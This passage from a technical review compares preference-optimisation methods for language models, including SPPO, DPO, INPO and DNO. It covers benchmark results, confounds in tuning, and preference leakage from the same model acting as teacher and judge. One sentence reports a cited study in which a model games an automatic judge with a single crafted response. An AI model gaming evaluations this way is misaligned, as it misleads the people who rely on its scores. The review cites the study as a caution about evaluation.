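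SPPO's lead over DPO is smaller when measured against a second DPO run, the public Snorkel model. Snorkel also came from three rounds of DPO, with the same starting model, prompts and annotator, and it reached 26.39. The two DPO runs are four points apart, about twice SPPO's lead over Snorkel. SPPO gained 11.4 points over the starting model and Snorkel gained 9.3, so DPO with hard labels achieved about four fifths of SPPO's improvement.

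| Final model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.11 | 14.72 | 12.6 | 7.51 | 41.93 |
| SPPO | 28.53 | 31.02 | 23.3 | 7.59 | 42.68 |
| Wu and colleagues' DPO | 22.30 | 23.39 | not reported | 7.09 | 32.30 |
| Snorkel's DPO | 26.39 | 30.22 | 20.7 | 7.58 | 36.77 |

On MT-Bench, SPPO's score fell to 7.21 after the first round and recovered to 7.49 and then 7.59. Wu and colleagues do not know why it fell. The final score is practically the same as Snorkel's.

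The methods differ more clearly on the mathematics test GSM8K. SPPO stayed near the starting score, while both DPO models lost at least five points. The test has 1,319 problems, so the standard error of each score is only about 1.4 points. But in the INPO experiments, which started from a different model, DPO raised GSM8K from 73.4 to 81.3 and SPPO raised it to 80.9. The DPO loss therefore does not always lower mathematics scores. The drop in the Mistral runs may come from their settings rather than from DPO's lack of a separate target for each response, which in SPPO is meant to keep good answers from becoming less probable.

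Wu and colleagues tuned both SPPO and DPO for PairRM win rate, but PairRM ranked SPPO's models above DPO's in every round. Either the DPO loss was less effective at raising that win rate, or the tuning missed better settings for DPO. Snorkel's result makes the second explanation plausible.

### Whether the loss or the win rates made the difference

Even with both methods perfectly tuned, a comparison of SPPO with DPO would not isolate the effect of the estimated win rates, because their loss functions differ in other ways. SPPO gives each response its own target, and at η = 1000 the gradient of its loss with respect to each response's log-probability hardly shrinks during training.

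*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) reduces DPO and SPPO to the same difference between two log-ratios and concludes that switching from DPO to SPPO does not change the optimisation target. This is wrong for the published SPPO loss, whose targets depend on the estimated win rates. The conclusion is closer to correct in practice, because at η = 1000 with hard labels, the part of the SPPO loss that depends only on the difference between the log-ratios dominates.

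A cleaner test would keep the SPPO loss and the selected pairs but replace the estimated win rates with hard labels. The closest published experiments rescaled the targets. Using two samples in SPPO's win-rate estimate and shrinking the targets, as Chen and colleagues did, each changed the final LC score by at most 1.4 points, so the exact values seem to matter little once the annotator has chosen a good answer and a bad one.

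### INPO from a shared starting model

Zhang and colleagues trained DPO, SPPO and INPO from the same Llama-3-8B model, which had been fine-tuned to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. They used two annotators, a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model.

| Method | Annotator | AlpacaEval LC | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
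| Iterative DPO | Bradley-Terry | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | Pairwise | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Pairwise | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO | Bradley-Terry | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| INPO without KL penalty | Pairwise | 41.6 | 36.5 | 8.31 |
| INPO | Pairwise | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

INPO, the method that never estimates a win rate, performed best here. Because it trained on selected pairs, its constant target also did not reflect the strength of the preference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that INPO benefits from avoiding the errors in SPPO's estimates. That is possible, but SPPO performed almost identically with two and five samples in the win-rate estimate, so it is doubtful that such errors lowered its score by ten points.

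Intransitive preferences cannot explain most of INPO's lead over DPO. With the Bradley-Terry annotator, whose labels cannot form a cycle, INPO still beat DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval and 10.5 on Arena-Hard. Switching to the pairwise annotator raised INPO's scores by another 5.0 points on AlpacaEval and 3.1 on Arena-Hard. It raised DPO's score by 5.4 points on Arena-Hard but only 0.2 on AlpacaEval. The annotators also differ in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the pairwise one does better on RewardBench, a test of preference models, so better labels could produce the gains from switching annotators even if no preferences were cyclic.

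Without the KL penalty, INPO scored 1.0 point lower on AlpacaEval and 1.3 lower on Arena-Hard with the pairwise annotator, and 2.2 and 1.1 points lower with the Bradley-Terry one. Zhang and colleagues call this a clear margin. MT-Bench scores also fell with both annotators, so the penalty probably helps a little, but each gap could arise between separate runs of the same method.

Without the penalty, INPO measures the gap from π_t and fits it to a constant, which is essentially iterative IPO. Iterative IPO finished last in the SPPO paper's experiments, at 20.06, but INPO without the penalty reached 41.6, far above DPO. The two setups used different starting models, annotators, numbers of sampled answers and settings, so a loss's rank can change from last to first between setups.

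### How much tuning could explain

Zhang and colleagues searched over five step sizes for INPO, from 10 to 500 in the notation used here. They ran DPO and SPPO from public code and report no search for either. This difference in tuning favours INPO by an unknown, possibly large, amount. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates in each of their experiments, and the choice changed win rates against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points. In runs by Nan and colleagues, INPO's score also varied widely with its settings.

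In a second set of runs, Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training. INPO again scored higher than SPPO, with 41.8 against 39.2, while DPO scored 35.4. INPO's lead over SPPO shrank from 9.8 points in the first set to 2.6. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier preference training left less room for improvement. SPPO's public settings may also have suited this model better, since Wu and colleagues had developed them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a similar Mistral model. A search over SPPO's settings on the first model could help distinguish these explanations and would take little compute.

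SPPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval in all four comparisons. It led by 6.2 points over Wu and colleagues' own DPO run, by 2.1 over Snorkel's, and by 4.3 and 3.8 in two sets of runs by Zhang and colleagues, who had no reason to favour SPPO. This consistency is better evidence than any single gap. On Arena-Hard, SPPO led Snorkel by 2.6 points, trailed DPO by 0.4 in one set of runs and led it by 0.8 in the other. Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts, so none of these differences is clearly distinguishable from zero.

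The SPPO and DPO runs by Tsai and colleagues do not help settle the matter. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 31.71, their SPPO run ended at 31.28 and their online DPO run at 29.92. They tuned both runs only by searching over two learning rates, and they draw no conclusion about either method. The results do show that an under-tuned baseline can easily end up below its starting score.

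In the later paper *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) replace the single opponent with a group of policies, such as earlier versions of the model. The ideal update starts from the geometric mean of those policies and uses the average win rate against them. They report that the method consistently outperforms earlier Nash-based methods on instruction-following tests.

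The gain does not necessarily come from better win-rate targets. The derivation of the loss replaces the win rates with a constant, as INPO does, and samples pairs from π_t. By the argument behind INPO's loss, labels on such pairs reflect win rates against π_t only. If the opponents are older policies, they affect the starting point of the update in this version of the loss, but not its targets.

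### What successive rounds contribute

The original DNO experiments test sampling and pair selection, not win-rate targets, because the version of DNO they train uses the DPO loss. Every method started from Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. Offline DPO made four passes over existing answers and scored 19.49. DNO ran for three rounds, each with new answers to a third of the prompts, and scored 22.59.

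One variant of DNO pooled the pairs from all three rounds, shuffled them and trained the starting model on them in a single pass. Its LC win rate on AlpacaEval was 18.58, four points below ordinary DNO and slightly below offline DPO, although the pairs came from the same models and annotator. Training in successive rounds therefore seems to help, perhaps because each round's answers come from the policy that trains on them. The evidence for this comes mainly from AlpacaEval, since the pooled variant scored higher than DNO on MT-Bench (7.70 against 7.48).

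Fresh samples also improved training in work outside the self-play literature. Tsai and colleagues cite *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), which found that refreshing the samples every few updates worked about as well as fully online training and much better than offline training. Any method that resamples its answers can gain this benefit, whatever training targets it uses.

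With about ten times as many prompts and six rounds, DNO reached 33.05 on AlpacaEval. The extra data did not help at first, since this run scored 21.81 after three rounds, slightly less than the smaller one. Most of the later gain came in the fifth round, when the AlpacaEval score rose from 22.93 to 32.06 while the MT-Bench score fell from 7.24 to 6.75. The model may therefore have learned something specific to AlpacaEval's judge. In the smaller run, the GSM8K score also fell from 63.5% to 54.2% over three rounds.

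### The re-implementation of DNO

Tsai and colleagues at Synopsys rebuilt DNO from its published description and found that it improved both of their starting models, raising Llama's score by 13.6 points and Mistral's by 11.7. After training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which reached 41.40 in the same evaluation.

They then removed parts of the method in separate runs. The table gives results on Llama after three rounds, with GPT-4o as the opponent.

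| Variant | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.90 | 41.77 | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 36.97 | 40.91 | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always the winner | 35.17 | 41.99 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's answer wins | 37.98 | 38.62 | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.00 | 41.61 | 2,489 |

The last variant started from a different checkpoint, so it should be compared with a run that scored 44.92 LC and 45.14 raw. Each change therefore lowered the LC score by 6 to 10 points.

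The differences are much smaller in the raw win rates. Without teacher answers the raw rate fell by less than a point, and with the teacher's answer always the winner it rose slightly. The length correction added two points to the full method, which wrote the longest answers, and took four to seven points from the three variants with the shortest answers, although it would be expected to penalise the longest answers most. Tsai and colleagues have not validated the correction for answers this long, so the size of these losses is doubtful.

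The DNO experiments also don't show how much the repeated rounds contributed. The run without teacher answers scored 36.97, almost the same as offline DPO. Tsai and colleagues propose training the starting model offline on the pairs from DNO's first round, with the same number of updates as the full method. This would test whether further rounds improve on training with one batch of teacher-rated answers.

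### One model as teacher, judge and opponent

In the re-implementation, GPT-4o wrote the teacher answers, rated the training candidates, judged the final comparisons and supplied the opposing answers. GPT-4 Turbo had the same four roles in the original DNO experiments. A student trained this way may score well partly because its answers resemble the judge's. In each round, a GPT-4o answer was the winner in between 23% and 67% of the newly selected pairs, so the student had many chances to learn GPT-4o's style.

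*Preference leakage* is a judge's tendency to favour student models trained on data from a related model. A 2026 study of that name, cited by Tsai and colleagues, found an average leakage score of about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the results, and about 3% to 9% when the generator and judge were different models from the same family. These figures come from other setups, so subtracting them from DNO's gains would not correct those gains for leakage.

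Runs with other annotators remove part of the overlap, and the students still made substantial gains. With Llama 3.1 70B rating the candidates, the Llama student reached 40.13 and kept 62% of the gain it had made with GPT-4o's ratings. With Mistral Large, the Mistral student reached 16.30 and kept 82%. The smaller gains could reflect less accurate ratings or less resemblance to the judge, which was still GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher answers in these runs.

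SPPO and INPO are less exposed to this problem because their annotators were small open models and their training used no teacher answers. Their evaluation scores still depend on GPT-4 Turbo's preferences. High scores from such a judge can be misleading even without leakage. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes a model that reaches an LC win rate of 86.5% by giving the same specially crafted response to every prompt.

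The most useful addition to the DNO results would be comparisons by an independent judge, preferably human. The re-implementation includes no human evaluation. Each of its configurations was also trained only once, so differences of a few points between variants may be due to chance.

### Image generation and group-based reinforcement learning

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adapts INPO to diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. Its method, Diff.-NPO, generates eight images per prompt, ranks them with five automatic scoring models and trains on the images with the best and worst average ranks. It uses DPO's logistic loss but, like INPO, measures the gap from a blend of the previous and reference policies. Online DPO is the special case in which the blend is entirely the reference policy, so the two methods differ only in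 the policy from which the gap is measured.

The table gives the average win rate against the untrained model, in percent, over the five scoring models.

| Model and test prompts | Online DPO | Diff.-NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | 74.84 | 78.49 |
| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | 74.22 | 77.68 |
| SDXL, Parti-Prompts | 72.01 | 77.02 |

The same five models chose the training pairs and scored the results, so the gains show that Diff.-NPO's images score higher on those models, not necessarily that people prefer them. On SDXL with Parti-Prompts, its images beat the untrained model's only 45.8% of the time on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text, but 85.0% of the time on an aesthetic score. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an equal blend of the two policies gave the best overall results in a sweep on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts. The main results use this blend, and choosing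 it on test prompts makes them somewhat optimistic.

Hu and colleagues also tried INPO's squared loss, which did substantially worse than the logistic loss. They point out that always labelling the best-ranked image as the winner violates the assumption behind INPO's constant target. Zhang and colleagues violated this assumption in the same way in their text experiments, but the squared loss still beat DPO.

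Win rates can also serve as rewards in group-based reinforcement learning, which several of the 2026 tournaments designed to save comparisons use. The best-known method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If the reward is the win rate within the group, that average is always 1/2. Each answer's advantage is then its win rate minus 1/2, which is also the weight SPPO gives it at the start of a round, up to the factor η. GRPO draws new samples much more often than SPPO, so the answers it compares come from a policy closer to the current one.

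The standard version of GRPO then divides the advantages by their standard deviation within the group, which removes information about how large the margins are. Five answers with win rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 get advantages of about 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41. Five nearly equal answers, with win rates from 0.54 down to 0.46 in equal steps, get the same advantages. Without the division, the advantages would reflect the strength of the preferences, and training would slow down as the policy's answers became equally good.
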